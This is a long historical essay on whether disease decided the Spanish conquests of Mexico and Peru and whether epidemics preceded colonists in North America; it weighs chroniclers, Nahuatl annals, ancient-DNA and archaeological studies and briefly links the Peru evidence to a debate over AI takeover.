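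The colonists had meanwhile begun to replace the dead with captives from other islands and the mainland, along with a small number of enslaved Africans. Puerto Rico, Jamaica and Cuba then went through the same collapse as Hispaniola. When smallpox struck, the friars warned the king that if it lasted two more months there would be no gold that year, and asked him to let the colonists import enslaved African men and women tax-free. The epidemic soon reached Mexico. After the Spaniards conquered Mexico, which still had millions of people to work for them, many colonists abandoned Hispaniola.

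## Whether disease decided the conquests of Mexico and Peru

The smallpox that broke out on Hispaniola in December 1518 reached Mexico about 16 months later, in the middle of a war. Peru also suffered a deadly epidemic, but it came several years before Pizarro's invasion, and historians disagree about whether Europeans had brought it. Both countries lost most of their people under Spanish rule, and in Mexico the worst epidemics may have come a generation after the conquest.

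### The war and the epidemic in Mexico

Cortés anchored off the Gulf coast of Mexico with eleven ships on 22 April 1519, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. Smallpox came a year later with Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. Ayllón, the official who had testified about the Taíno in 1517, sailed with Narváez and reported in August 1520 that Indigenous Cubans in the expedition had infected the island of Cozumel and then the mainland near Veracruz. Many later chroniclers blamed a single enslaved African instead. McCaa notes that historians on both sides of the debate agree that smallpox arrived in April or May 1520.

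The table shows the timeline of the war alongside that of the epidemic. The smallpox dates come from McCaa's study of sources in Spanish and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and many of their neighbours.

| Date | War | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | Cortés lands | Not yet in Mexico |
| November 1519 | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and seizes the emperor Moctezuma | Not yet in Mexico |
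| April–May 1520 | Narváez lands | Breaks out near Veracruz |
| 30 June 1520 | The Aztecs drive the Spaniards out of the capital | Spreading slowly inland |
| July–September 1520 | Cortés recovers in Tlaxcala | Reaches Tlaxcala and Tepeaca, 150 miles from the coast |
| Late September to about early December 1520 | Cortés prepares to return | Lasts 60 days in the capital and kills the new emperor, Cuitláhuac |
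| January 1521 | Cortés enters Texcoco, near the capital | Many warriors are still recovering |
| Late May to August 1521 | Siege and fall of the capital | Outbreak in the capital already over |

The Aztecs defeated Cortés before smallpox reached their capital, and he lost the city and much of his army. This is the closest thing to a test of what he could do without the epidemic. But he kept his most important allies. When the Aztecs tried to unite the neighbouring peoples against him in the following weeks, Maxixcatzin, one of the rulers of Tlaxcala, persuaded the Tlaxcalans to remain loyal to the Spaniards. Maxixcatzin later died of smallpox, on an unrecorded date, but the Tlaxcalans had already made their choice, so the epidemic does not explain why they fought for Cortés.

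The outbreak in the capital also ended about six months before the siege began. Jones imagines an alternative in which smallpox struck after Cortés's first retreat instead of during the siege, but this is close to what the Nahuatl sources describe. If these dates are right, smallpox cannot have disabled the defenders during the siege. Sickness helped Cortés more in January 1521. Bernal Díaz, a soldier who marched with him, wrote that they entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many warriors there were still too weak to fight.

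### What smallpox changed

The epidemic's most important victim was probably Cuitláhuac, who had led the forces that drove the Spaniards out. He reigned for only 80 days. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns to secure their allegiance, but Cuitláhuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this before Cortés returned. Cortés then won over the subject towns one by one, often by diplomacy. McCaa quotes a military historian who considers the Spanish victory "more political than military" and attributes it partly to the deaths of two Aztec kings. Smallpox killed only one of them, since Moctezuma died during the fighting of June 1520.

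Rulers on both sides died, and Cortés often had a say in who replaced them. He told the king in 1522 that many chiefs were dying of smallpox and that their people wanted him to appoint successors. He had a motive to say this, because his licence had allowed him only to explore and take captives, and he needed to justify acting as a governor. But Díaz was in Tlaxcala when Cortés made some of these appointments. Even if the epidemic weakened allies and enemies equally, it could have strengthened Cortés's position by letting him settle successions.

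Acquired immunity to smallpox protected Cortés and most of his Spanish soldiers. The disease was so common among Spanish children that one sixteenth-century physician thought it remarkable that a man he knew had escaped it until after the age of 20. But by the figures Kokotajlo uses, Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the army that besieged the capital. Their immunity kept the alliance's leadership intact, but the Indigenous warriors who did most of the fighting were as vulnerable as the Aztecs.

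The conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia testified in the early 1540s that the epidemic had killed more than a quarter of the Indigenous population. He said it had hastened the end of the fighting by killing warriors and captains the Spaniards would otherwise have faced. His testimony is more credible because he was asking the Crown to reward him for his part in the siege, and so had no obvious reason to suggest that disease had made it easier. However, he claimed only that the epidemic shortened the war.

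The Franciscan friar Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, wrote instead that smallpox mainly killed the poor and children, whereas the siege killed lords and leaders. Nahuatl annals name several rulers who died of smallpox, including lords of Chalco and Cuauhtitlan, so the epidemic killed some of the elite too. But most annalists cared more about rulers than about commoners, so the deaths they recorded don't show that rulers died at a higher rate than other people.

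### How severe was the epidemic of 1520?

Brooks bases his claim of a mild epidemic on the argument that the chroniclers who described mass death were repeating Motolinía, who had likened Mexico's sufferings to the ten plagues of Egypt. If he is right, several accounts that seem independent come from one writer, who had a religious reason to exaggerate.

McCaa shows that others reported the toll of smallpox before Motolinía did. Ayllón wrote in 1520 that smallpox had done great harm, and Cortés wrote in 1522 that many chiefs were dying of it. Both wrote from their own experience, within two years of the epidemic and before Motolinía reached Mexico. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, recorded that Cuitláhuac had died of smallpox. Motolinía cannot have been his source for this, because Motolinía never mentions Cuitláhuac.

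The Nahuatl sources also make a mild epidemic unlikely. The annalist of Tecamachalco, a town southeast of Tlaxcala, recorded smallpox as the main event of 1520 and did not mention the conquest. The annals of Cuauhtitlan list only two epidemics for the century before the Spaniards arrived, which suggests that annalists ignored minor outbreaks. Elders who had lived through the war told another Franciscan, Bernardino de Sahagún, that very many people died and that some starved because nobody could look after them. They added that people whose pustules were far apart suffered little. That remark describes only the lighter cases, though Brooks takes the elders' account as evidence that few died.

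Brooks has a stronger case for rejecting the claim that half the population died. A text known as Motolinía's *Historia* says that more than half the people died in most provinces. McCaa accepts evidence that an editor, probably in Spain, abridged and altered a longer work to make this text. The longer version says that half died in some provinces and slightly fewer in others. McCaa thinks that between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range. The middle is about 30 percent, which is also the loss that the final-size equation gives for a population with no immunity and an ordinary case fatality rate.

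However, it may be wrong to assume an ordinary case fatality rate. McCaa cites research suggesting that most smallpox in sixteenth-century Europe was a mild form, and that the disease became a major killer there only in the following century. If the mild form also reached Mexico, something else must explain a loss of 30 percent, and McCaa stresses the lack of nursing. During an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, 24 of the 421 patients who accepted care died, or 6 percent. In a settlement about half that size that refused care, 163 people died, or 74 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as earlier exposure, so nursing may not account for the whole gap. But even a much smaller effect would be enough for the mild form to cause a severe epidemic in Mexico.

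McCaa's sources show that smallpox killed many people in central Mexico and weakened the Aztec state a few months before the final campaign, though they do not establish a death toll. Brooks's claim that the epidemic was mild is therefore hard to defend.

### The death of Huayna Capac

According to the encyclopedia article *Huayna Capac (c. 1488–c. 1527)*, the Inca emperor Huayna Capac spent nearly twenty years away from his capital, Cuzco, and preferred to hold court in Quito, far to the north. He died in an epidemic that also killed many of his relatives, including his heir. Two of his sons, Huáscar in Cuzco and Atahualpa in the north, then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro captured him at Cajamarca in November 1532.

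When Pizarro attacked Atahualpa at Cajamarca, the epidemic was at least four years in the past. It was not disabling Atahualpa's soldiers, and tens of thousands of them were camped nearby. Even if the epidemic had earlier killed half the men who might have served, the ambush would probably have gone the same way against an army twice as large, because the target was Atahualpa himself. Disease could therefore have helped Pizarro at Cajamarca only through the civil war, which had divided the empire, killed many of its soldiers and left Huáscar's supporters willing to help Atahualpa's enemies.

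That war had other possible causes besides the epidemic. The emperor's long absence had given the empire a second centre of power, and Inca nobles had fought over the succession before. Huayna Capac's sons might have gone to war whenever he died, whatever the cause. But if he had lived another ten years, or if his chosen heir had survived him, Pizarro would probably have faced a united empire. His death was plausibly decisive for the events of 1532, but whether disease from Europe was decisive depends on what killed him.

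### Was it smallpox?

In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013) call the written evidence for any smallpox epidemic in the Andes before 1558 "thin and contradictory". McCaa had defended the severity of the Mexican epidemic against Brooks, so his doubts about Peru do not come from a general reluctance to blame smallpox. Popular accounts usually treat the matter as settled. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, for example, describes smallpox sweeping through the emperor's camp in the spring of 1528.

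The sources for Peru are much weaker because no European witnessed the epidemic. Spanish chroniclers wrote decades later, from what Quechua-speaking Inca nobles told them. *A Case of Mistaken Identity!* (Kiracofe, 2004) compares their accounts. One chronicler reported that the emperor, Huayna Capac, died of fevers, while others said it was smallpox or measles. Juan de Betanzos, who spoke fluent Quechua and had married into the Inca royal family, described a skin disease and "leprosy" that deprived the emperor of his senses. PBS recounts that by 1613 the story included a supernatural messenger with a box of butterfly-like things that brought the pestilence.

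Kiracofe also traces how an uncertain diagnosis came to be treated as fact. In 1951 the medical historian Juan Lastres leaned toward smallpox but wrote that the diagnosis fluctuated between smallpox and typhus. Dobyns and Cook later cited him as an authority for smallpox without mentioning his doubts.

The route is uncertain too. Lastres thought traders could have carried the disease south from Panama. In Mexico, smallpox took about four months to travel 150 miles inland. At that speed, it would have taken about a year and a half to cover the roughly 600 miles from Panama to Quito, so it could have arrived by the mid-1520s. But this would have required an unbroken chain of infected people through some thinly settled country, and nobody has documented one.

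Kiracofe's own candidate is bartonellosis, a bacterial disease native to the Andes and spread by sand flies. It begins with a dangerous fever and severe anaemia, and blood-filled warts may appear later. Local people often have some immunity, but outsiders can fall seriously ill. Huayna Capac was a highlander who had recently been in a part of coastal Ecuador where the disease still occurs. In 1858 a doctor described a similar case of a man from the Peruvian highlands who went down into an infected area and died covered in warts.

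An outbreak among Pizarro's own men shows how easily chroniclers could misidentify a disease. As many as 60 of them, about a quarter, died on the coast of Ecuador in 1531, and one Spaniard described their illness as a kind of smallpox. He was probably wrong, because most Spanish adults were immune to smallpox. The soldiers may not have had bartonellosis either, since one historian of the disease considered that coast too dry for the sand flies that carry it and suggested yaws. Bartonellosis also fits the Inca epidemic poorly in one respect, because a disease that depends on sand flies would have had difficulty spreading from Quito to Cuzco, more than a thousand miles away through mountains.

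In August 2026 researchers announced the first smallpox genomes from the conquest period, too late for Blevins and colleagues' 2025 review. They came from two mummified people in northern Chile. Archaeology Magazine's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (2026) reports that the two had the same strain and may have caught it in the same outbreak. *Telltale DNA*, an article from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, calls the find definitive proof of smallpox among people of the Inca Empire. But the remains date from between 1492 and 1631, a range that runs from before Pizarro's invasion to almost a century after it. The genomes prove that smallpox reached the southern Andes but do not show whether it arrived before the civil war.

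If smallpox killed Huayna Capac, a European disease divided the Inca Empire shortly before the Europeans invaded. But the evidence is inconclusive, and he may have died of a local disease, in which case Pizarro benefited from a political accident unrelated to contact between the two continents. The confident claims about Peru in the debate over AI takeover therefore rest on a diagnosis that may be wrong.

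### Cocoliztli, 1545 and 1576

Two later epidemics in Mexico may have killed more people than the smallpox of 1520. Contemporaries called them cocoliztli, a Nahuatl word for pestilence. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, give these estimates:

| Epidemic | Deaths (millions) | Share of the Indigenous population |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1519–20 | 5–8 | not given |
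| Cocoliztli, 1545–48 | 5–15 | up to 80% |
| Cocoliztli, 1576–78 | 2–2.5 | about 50% |

These tolls assume a very large population before the conquest. McCaa lists estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 from 4.5 million to 30 million, and at the lower end there would not have been enough people for even the smallest toll given for 1519–20. The figure for 1576 is also hard to accept for central Mexico alone, which had about 2.7 million people in 1568 and still had 1.5 million in 1650.

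People who lived through the epidemics disagreed about which was the deadliest. Sahagún, who said he had buried 10,000 people in one district in 1545, thought it was that year's epidemic. The historian Juan Bautista Pomar, writing in the 1580s, thought the smallpox of 1520 had been worse. McCaa suspects that the death rate was higher in 1545 and 1576, but that the 1520 epidemic may have killed more people because the population was larger then.

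Nobody knows what cocoliztli was. Francisco Hernández, the Crown's chief physician in Mexico, saw the epidemic of 1576 and described high fever, black tongue, dark urine, swellings behind the ears and heavy bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth. Patients often died within three or four days. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that no known European or African disease matches these symptoms. They add that the epidemics struck the highlands and largely spared the coasts, although a disease brought by ship should have affected both. They propose that the cause was a native virus carried by rodents.

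Their evidence includes tree rings from Durango, in northern Mexico, which show that both epidemics happened during the worst drought there in 600 years. In their scenario, drought crowds rodents around the remaining food and water, where the virus spreads among them. When rain returns, the rodents multiply and enter fields and houses. Something similar happened in the southwestern United States in 1993, when deer mice increased tenfold after a long drought and a hantavirus infected people. The 1545 epidemic also began in a short wet spell during the long drought.

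But nine of ten smaller cocoliztli epidemics between 1559 and 1642 began in dry years. A theory that allows an epidemic to begin in either a dry year or a wet one is hard to test. We also can't tell whether nine of ten is unusual without knowing how common dry years were. If half of all years were dry, at least nine of ten epidemics would begin in dry years by chance about 1 percent of the time. If two-thirds were dry, this would happen about 10 percent of the time.

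Drought is not specific evidence of a rodent-borne disease either. *Drought and Epidemic Typhus, Central Mexico, 1655–1918* examined 22 epidemics of typhus, which lice spread, and found that 19 coincided with drought in east-central Mexico. Drought also causes hunger, migration and crowding, which can make many diseases worse.

### What the *Salmonella* genomes show

Archaeologists found a cemetery from the epidemic of 1545 at Teposcolula-Yucundaa in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. *Salmonella enterica genomes recovered from victims of a major 16th century epidemic* (Vågene, Campana and colleagues, first released in 2017) reports DNA from *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C in the teeth of ten people from the cemetery, but in none of the people buried at the site before the Spaniards came. This bacterium causes paratyphoid, a fever similar to typhoid, and the team proposed that it had contributed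 to the deaths.

The bacterium was in Europe well before Columbus. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* cites a genome from a thirteenth-century skeleton in Norway. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* found the lineage known from colonial Mexico in a Spanish soldier. Europeans could therefore have brought it across the Atlantic, perhaps as healthy carriers or with their livestock.

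This is good evidence that people in one town had paratyphoid when they died, but weak evidence that paratyphoid caused the whole epidemic. The search covered bacteria and DNA viruses with known genomes. It could not have detected RNA viruses, because RNA rarely survives in buried remains. These include hantaviruses and the other rodent viruses that Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspect. Blevins and colleagues consider the cause still uncertain. They note that researchers have also found the bacterium in colonial burials unconnected with any epidemic, and that paratyphoid does not match the rapid deaths and heavy bleeding well.

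The death toll is also hard to explain by paratyphoid C alone. Untreated, the disease kills up to about 15 percent of patients today, so at that rate it would have killed no more than that share of Mexico's population even if everyone had caught it. For it to kill half the population, hunger and overwork would have had to make it more than three times as deadly. Paratyphoid may have been one of several infections that spread together, or people may already have been carrying it when another disease killed them.

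*Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* reports that Indigenous people suffered most from cocoliztli, followed by Africans, while Europeans suffered less. This could be because the disease was introduced and Europeans had acquired immunity to it. But Acuna-Soto and colleagues attribute the pattern to a native disease that hit Indigenous people hardest because they worked in rodent-infested fields and the encomienda left them hungry and exhausted. If they are right, the conquest contributed to one of Mexico's deadliest epidemics by changing how people lived rather than by bringing a disease from Europe.

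### Victory and lasting control

Smallpox probably helps explain why Tenochtitlan fell as early as August 1521. It killed Cuitláhuac, an effective emperor, while he was trying to rebuild his alliances, and it let Cortés influence the succession in other towns. It is much less clear that the city would have survived without the epidemic. Cortés already had the Tlaxcalans as allies, reinforcements were reaching him, and many of the Aztecs' subjects resented paying them tribute. Cuitláhuac had the best chance of stopping Cortés, but he had failed to win over Tlaxcala before he fell ill.

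The cocoliztli epidemics cannot have contributed to the Spanish victory in Mexico, and Spanish rule did not depend on them at first, because the Spaniards had already governed central Mexico for 24 years when the epidemic of 1545 began. In Peru, fewer than 200 Spaniards, together with Indigenous allies, survived a siege of Cuzco by a huge Inca army in 1536–37, more than twenty years before the smallpox epidemic of 1558. One Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. In 1565, a Spaniard noted smallpox scars on the face of its ruler, Titu Cusi Yupanqui.

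Over several generations, disease did much more to secure Spanish control. Tlaxcala had been on the winning side and might have become a serious rival to the Spaniards, but its population collapsed too. Texcoco surrendered to Cortés without a fight, but Pomar wrote that it had fewer than 600 citizens in the 1580s, down from 15,000, a loss of 96 percent if his figures are right. Losses like these made a successful revolt much less likely and left land empty for colonists to claim.

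The population kept falling for other reasons besides disease. Francisco Ceynos, a judge who spent more than thirty years in Mexico, wrote in 1565 that excessive tribute and mistreatment had reduced the population as much as illness had. The Spaniards did not welcome the decline, because they lived on Indigenous labour and tribute. During the epidemic of 1576, Sahagún feared that the Indigenous people would die out and the land would return to wilderness, because there were too few Spaniards to settle it.

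## Whether epidemics ran ahead of colonists in North America

The smallpox that killed Cuitláhuac in 1520 may have spread beyond Mexico. If it went north, it could have emptied much of what is now the United States generations before any colonist settled there, and colonial rule would have had no part in those deaths. If epidemics came only after missions, slave traders and settlers, their effects were not independent of colonization.

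### The argument for unseen pandemics

Dobyns made the best-known case for early spread in *Their Number Become Thinned* (1983). According to History Notebook's *Praise and Expectations* (2008), he argued that the Mexican epidemic may have spread across the whole continent. His evidence included a letter from Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, to John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts. Williams wrote it more than a century after the Mexican epidemic, since he reached New England only in 1631.

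The claim affects population estimates because every unseen epidemic raises the starting figure. If the first observers recorded C people, and k earlier epidemics had each killed a share m of the population, the original number was:

C / (1 − m)^k

Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) quotes a 1978 atlas that put the population north of the Rio Grande at 1 million, an estimate that dates back to at least 1928. Starting from 1 million, Dobyns's estimate of 18 million would require about eight unrecorded epidemics that each killed 30 percent of the population, or about four that each killed half. Jones reports that archaeologists' estimates range from 2 to 12 million, which would require between two and seven epidemics at 30 percent. This calculation assumes that the population didn't recover between epidemics, so it overstates the original population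 if it did.

Smallpox would have needed a long chain of infections to reach northern New Mexico, about 1,200 miles beyond Mexico City. According to the University of Minnesota's *Rhetorical exaggeration vs. evidence*, it took three to five months to spread the 300 miles from Veracruz to Mexico City, through densely settled country. At the same pace, it would have needed between one and two more years to get there. Each infection follows the last by two or three weeks, so at least 17 people would have had to catch it in turn, many of them in dry and thinly settled country.

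If the chain ran through 20 communities and each had a 90 percent chance of infecting the next, smallpox would reach the last one only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would get there 82 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and having several routes would make smallpox more likely to arrive. But Dobyns's claim still depends heavily on regular contact between neighbouring peoples.

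### The Southeast, from de Soto to the slave trade

Hernando de Soto, who had served under Pizarro in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and spent the next three years looking for another rich empire. His chroniclers described large towns near the Mississippi. French expeditions that came down the river in the 1670s and 1680s found far fewer people. Many writers have inferred that de Soto's men, or the pigs they brought, introduced a devastating epidemic.

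This inference relies on two observations made about 140 years apart. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would lose three-quarters of its people in that time, so the contrast could have resulted from an epidemic in 1541, one in 1670, or a slow decline without any major epidemic. De Soto's army also killed many people and seized food from the towns it passed through.

One chronicler of de Soto's expedition reported a recent pestilence at Cofitachequi, in what is now South Carolina, where the Spaniards saw abandoned towns. If he was right, disease had arrived before de Soto, but not necessarily before other Europeans, since Ayllón had led a failed attempt to colonize the same coast in 1526.

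Kelton, in *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007), argues that the Southeast had no region-wide smallpox epidemic until the 1690s. He thinks earlier outbreaks stayed local because buffer zones separated many of the peoples of the interior, and too few travellers crossed these zones to spread infection. The English trade in Indigenous slaves removed this protection.

The historian Elizabeth Fenn summarises Kelton's account in a 2008 review for the online history journal Commonplace. Around 1659 the Westo people moved from Virginia to the Savannah River, where they used English guns to capture their neighbours and sell them in Virginia. Twenty years later, Carolina traders enlisted the Shawnee to enslave and expel the Westo. The Yamasee and the Upper Creeks also began supplying captives, and Creek raiders went west to capture Choctaws. People who feared the raids crowded into fortified villages,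 where infections could spread more easily. Smallpox broke out in Virginia in 1696 and spread along the trade routes as far as the Gulf Coast and the Mississippi Valley. Influenza, measles, yellow fever and other infections struck the survivors between 1698 and 1711.

The history of Charleston, the main port of the Carolina colony, fits this late date. The English founded the colony in 1670, but US Deadly Events' *1697-1698 — Smallpox, Charleston, SC* quotes a medical historian who dates the town's first smallpox outbreak to 1697 and puts the deaths at 200 to 300. By that dating, Charleston went 27 years without an outbreak even though it traded with places where smallpox was endemic.

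As on Hispaniola, the deaths damaged the colonists' business. By 1708, slave raiders had to go as far as the tip of Florida to find captives. The Yamasee could not supply enough captives and feared that the Carolinians would enslave them next. In 1715 they attacked the colony. They lost the war, and the English enslaved many of them.

Fenn finds Kelton's account of the 1696 epidemic convincing but doubts that he can rule out earlier ones. Kelton argues that central Mexico and the Southeast had no direct links because no goods from central Mexico have turned up at archaeological sites in the Southeast. Fenn answers that smallpox can spread without direct links, through a chain of neighbours who infect one another. Such a chain was possible, but Dobyns's argument needs evidence that one existed. Another review of Kelton's book, Campbell (2009), also calls his treatment of the years before 1659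 contentious and somewhat speculative.

Spanish Florida is a harder case for Kelton's thesis. Facing South's *In the Midst of Great Death* (1992) says that epidemics had ravaged the region for nearly a century by the time a missionary there reported a rich harvest of souls "in the midst of great numbers of deaths". But Kelton's thesis allows for local outbreaks, and people who died at a mission were already living among colonists. Their deaths would contradict it only if the infection had spread from the missions deep into the interior.

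### The Jemez villages of New Mexico

Spaniards first reached New Mexico in 1539 but did not build missions among the Jemez, a Pueblo people in the mountains west of Santa Fe, until the 1620s. This gap lets researchers separate the effects of first contact from those of colonization. Liebmann and colleagues (2016) used it in *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* to test whether epidemics had arrived before the missionaries.

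Archaeologists first estimated how many people 18 ruined villages could have housed. They measured the size and shape of the rubble mounds using lidar, which maps the ground with laser pulses from an aircraft. They then used a formula to estimate each village's floor area from its rubble, and calculated the maximum number of residents from the floor area. *Using Surface Archaeology to Estimate Ancestral Jemez Population Dynamics, AD 1300-1700* describes how the formula was derived from Pueblo villages built after 1680, for which historical records were also available.

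The team then used tree rings to date when people left the villages. Villagers clear the surrounding trees for fuel, building and farming, so new trees take hold only after the villagers leave. Liebmann told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that tree growth at the villages increased sharply between 1630 and 1650. Fire scars in the wood gave similar dates. Until about 1620 fires were small and scattered, because fields acted as firebreaks. As the forest grew back, fires spread much more widely.

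The Jemez population was stable through the sixteenth century, according to Archaeology Magazine's *What Happened After 1492?*, and Liebmann concludes that no great pandemic reached the area before the Spaniards or when they first occupied it. The population then fell from roughly 6,500 in the 1620s to fewer than 900 in the 1690s, according to a news release from Southern Methodist University. The study puts the loss at 87 percent.

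The Jemez lost seven-eighths of their people over 70 years, an average decline of about 2.9 percent a year. This is close to the slow decline Jones describes, so it could have happened without any single catastrophic epidemic. The researchers attribute the loss to disease, violence and famine together, and their method cannot separate the effects of the three.

The study is good evidence against an early loss of 90 percent but weaker evidence against a smaller epidemic. A village's walls stay the same size when some of its residents die. If smallpox had killed 30 percent of the Jemez in 1540 and the population had then grown by 0.5 percent a year, it would have recovered by about 1612. At that rate, recovery from a 90 percent loss would have taken more than 450 years.

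The dates when people abandoned villages may not be when they died, since missionaries often moved people from scattered villages into mission towns. Some of those missing in the 1690s may also have joined other peoples during the Pueblo revolt against Spain, which began in 1680.

### What each dating method can miss

Archaeologists have several ways to date a decline that nobody recorded, each with a different blind spot.

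| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written counts | Losses after observers arrived | Everything earlier |
| Size of ruined buildings | The most people a village could house | Empty rooms, and losses followed by recovery |
| Age of trees on ruins | When people stopped clearing the land | Whether they died or moved away |
| Pooled radiocarbon dates | Growth and decline over centuries | Changes within a few decades |

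Pooling radiocarbon dates is the only one of these methods that archaeologists have applied to the whole continent. They assume that more people leave more bones, charcoal and other material to date. The raw totals can mislead, because archaeologists dig more in some regions than in others and older remains are more likely to have decayed. In *Spatiotemporal distribution of Holocene populations in North America*, Chaput, Kriesche and colleagues (2015) corrected for both problems statistically.

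A newer reconstruction suggests that North America's population was well below its peak when Columbus sailed. In *Spatiotemporal distribution of the North American Indigenous population prior to European contact*, Kelly, Mackie and colleagues (2025) found that the population peaked around 1150 and then declined, with a brief recovery shortly before 1500. The net fall by 1500 was at least 30 percent, according to a news report in Science (2025). Cahokia, a large settlement near present-day St Louis, was empty by 1350. Archaeology Magazine's *How Many People Lived in North America Before the Arrival of Europeans?* lists drought and failing crops among the likely causes of the decline.

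An abandoned town that a European saw in 1540 or 1680 may therefore have been empty since before 1492. Anyone who attributes the abandonment of such towns to Old World disease without dating it will overestimate the early epidemics. But a single radiocarbon date is often uncertain by several decades, so pooled dates can't easily distinguish a collapse that began in 1520 from one that began in 1600. The reconstruction casts doubt on some of the evidence for early pandemics but doesn't directly test whether they happened.

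### New England, 1616 to 1619

Dobyns's picture fits coastal New England best. An epidemic began there in 1616 or 1617 and lasted until at least 1619. According to American Heritage's *God…would Destroy Them, And Give Their Country To Another People…* (2024), it spread from southern Maine to Narragansett Bay, but no more than 20 or 30 miles inland. In December 1620 the Pilgrims, English religious dissenters, founded Plymouth on the site of Patuxet, an empty Wampanoag village. Weeds had overrun the cornfields but trees had not returned, so the colonists had little to clear before planting.

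According to ICT's *The Politics of Plague*, the accepted account is that 90 to 95 percent of the population died. *New Hypothesis for Cause of Epidemic among Native Americans, New England, 1616–1619* (Marr and Cathey, 2010) reports estimates from one-third to 90 percent, none based on reliable counts. American Heritage points out that a village could lose 90 percent of its people even if the disease killed fewer, because some survivors starved and others fled.

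The epidemic preceded the settlers but not other Europeans, who had visited the region for about a century. Marr and Cathey cite an observer who counted more than 300 European ships off Newfoundland in 1578. English captains also kidnapped people along the coast. In 1614, one captain took Tisquantum, or Squanto, from Patuxet and sold him into slavery. Tisquantum later returned and became the Pilgrims' interpreter.

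Nobody knows what the disease was. Only one surviving account comes from a European who saw its effects for himself. Thomas Dermer, the captain who found the empty villages in 1619, called it "the Plague" and described sores and spots. In 1674 a colonist wrote that old people remembered the bodies turning yellow. No proposed diagnosis fits all the evidence:

- Smallpox would explain the high death toll, but Europeans would have recognized it, and it would probably have spread farther inland.
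- Plague was familiar to Europeans too, but Dermer did not mention its typical swellings in the groin and armpits, and it did not establish itself among New England's wild rodents.
- Yellow fever causes jaundice, but mosquitoes carry it, and this epidemic continued through the winter.

Marr and Cathey propose leptospirosis as the cause. People catch this bacterial disease from water or soil contaminated with rodent urine, and ship rats could have brought it from Europe. Its severe form can cause jaundice and bleeding. They think the Wampanoag were highly exposed because they often went barefoot and plunged into ponds after using sweat lodges, while the English wore boots and rarely bathed.

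The highest fatality rate for leptospirosis that Marr and Cathey cite from the older medical literature is 48 percent, in Japan. A loss of 90 percent would therefore require repeated infections over several years, as they suggest, or many deaths from other causes. Leptospirosis is more plausible if the true loss was nearer to one-third.

The explanation for why Europeans escaped also depends on the diagnosis. Some English visitors reportedly slept in huts with the dying and did not get even a headache. If the disease was common in Europe, they may have acquired immunity as children. If it was leptospirosis, they may have had less contact with infected water. It is therefore uncertain whether this was a virgin soil epidemic in Crosby's sense, although he used it as an example of one.

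Booss (2019) argues in *Survival of the Pilgrims* that the sharp southern boundary of the epidemic mattered more than its cause. By his estimates, the Wampanoag had 3,000 warriors before the epidemic and only a few hundred afterwards. Their rivals across the bay, the Narragansett, escaped it and still had about 5,000. In March 1621 the Wampanoag leader Massasoit made a treaty with the Pilgrims, mainly because he needed help against the Narragansett.

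Half of Plymouth's 102 colonists had died during the winter, and at times only six or seven were healthy enough to care for the rest or fight. Massasoit came to the negotiations with 60 men and could have destroyed the colony. It was saved because disease had hit one Indigenous people harder than another, and fear also helped. Squanto told the Wampanoag that the English kept the plague buried under their storehouse, and Massasoit later asked the governor to release it against his enemies.

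The epidemic was plausibly decisive for Plymouth's survival, and Marr and Cathey think it was also crucial to the Massachusetts Bay colony, founded about a decade later, because few people were left to resist. But Jamestown survived an attack in 1622 that killed a third of its colonists, so a stronger Indigenous population might have delayed English settlement of New England without preventing it.

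According to the New England Historical Society's *Exactly How New England's Indian Population Was Decimated*, the Narragansett had their first epidemic in 1633, when smallpox killed 700 of their 7,800 people. That is a loss of 9 percent, or less if Booss's population estimate of 20,000 is right. The figures Ostler gives for the Mohegan and Pequot in the same year imply a loss of 81 percent. Smallpox seems unlikely to have killed neighbouring peoples at such different rates, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

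### Why epidemics came so late

In each of these regions, the first well-documented regional epidemic or collapse came long after the first Europeans arrived. The delay was even longer in California, where, according to Nautilus' *How Disease Really Spread in the Americas*, smallpox and measles did not reach the region until the early 1800s.

| Region | First Europeans | First well-documented epidemic or collapse | What had changed |
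|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 1513 | 1696–1700 | The slave trade linked distant peoples |
| Northern New Mexico | 1539 | After the 1620s | Missions opened |
| Coastal New England | Early 1500s | 1616–19 | Trade and kidnapping had increased |
| California | 1542 | Early 1800s | Spain had founded missions and towns |

Better records explain some of this pattern, because colonists were there to describe the later epidemics. An earlier outbreak in the interior Southeast could have gone unrecorded. But the Jemez study, which does not depend on colonists' reports for the sixteenth century, found no early collapse.

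Nautilus describes a mathematical model in which the first European ships did not make widespread outbreaks inevitable or immediate. An infection could die out during the voyage, as the case of the Taíno interpreters suggests, or fail to spread after landing. If an epidemic has a 1 percent chance of taking hold each year, the average wait is 100 years, but the wait falls to ten years if regular shipping and settlement raise that chance to 10 percent.

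Colonization could therefore bring epidemics by increasing traffic, even where it caused no hunger or violence. The late dates are evidence against Dobyns's practice of assuming unseen pandemics across the continent, but they do not prove that colonial cruelty made the later epidemics so deadly. In the Southeast, the effects of traffic and cruelty are hard to separate because smallpox spread largely through the slave trade.

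## Depopulation and delayed conquest in the Pacific islands

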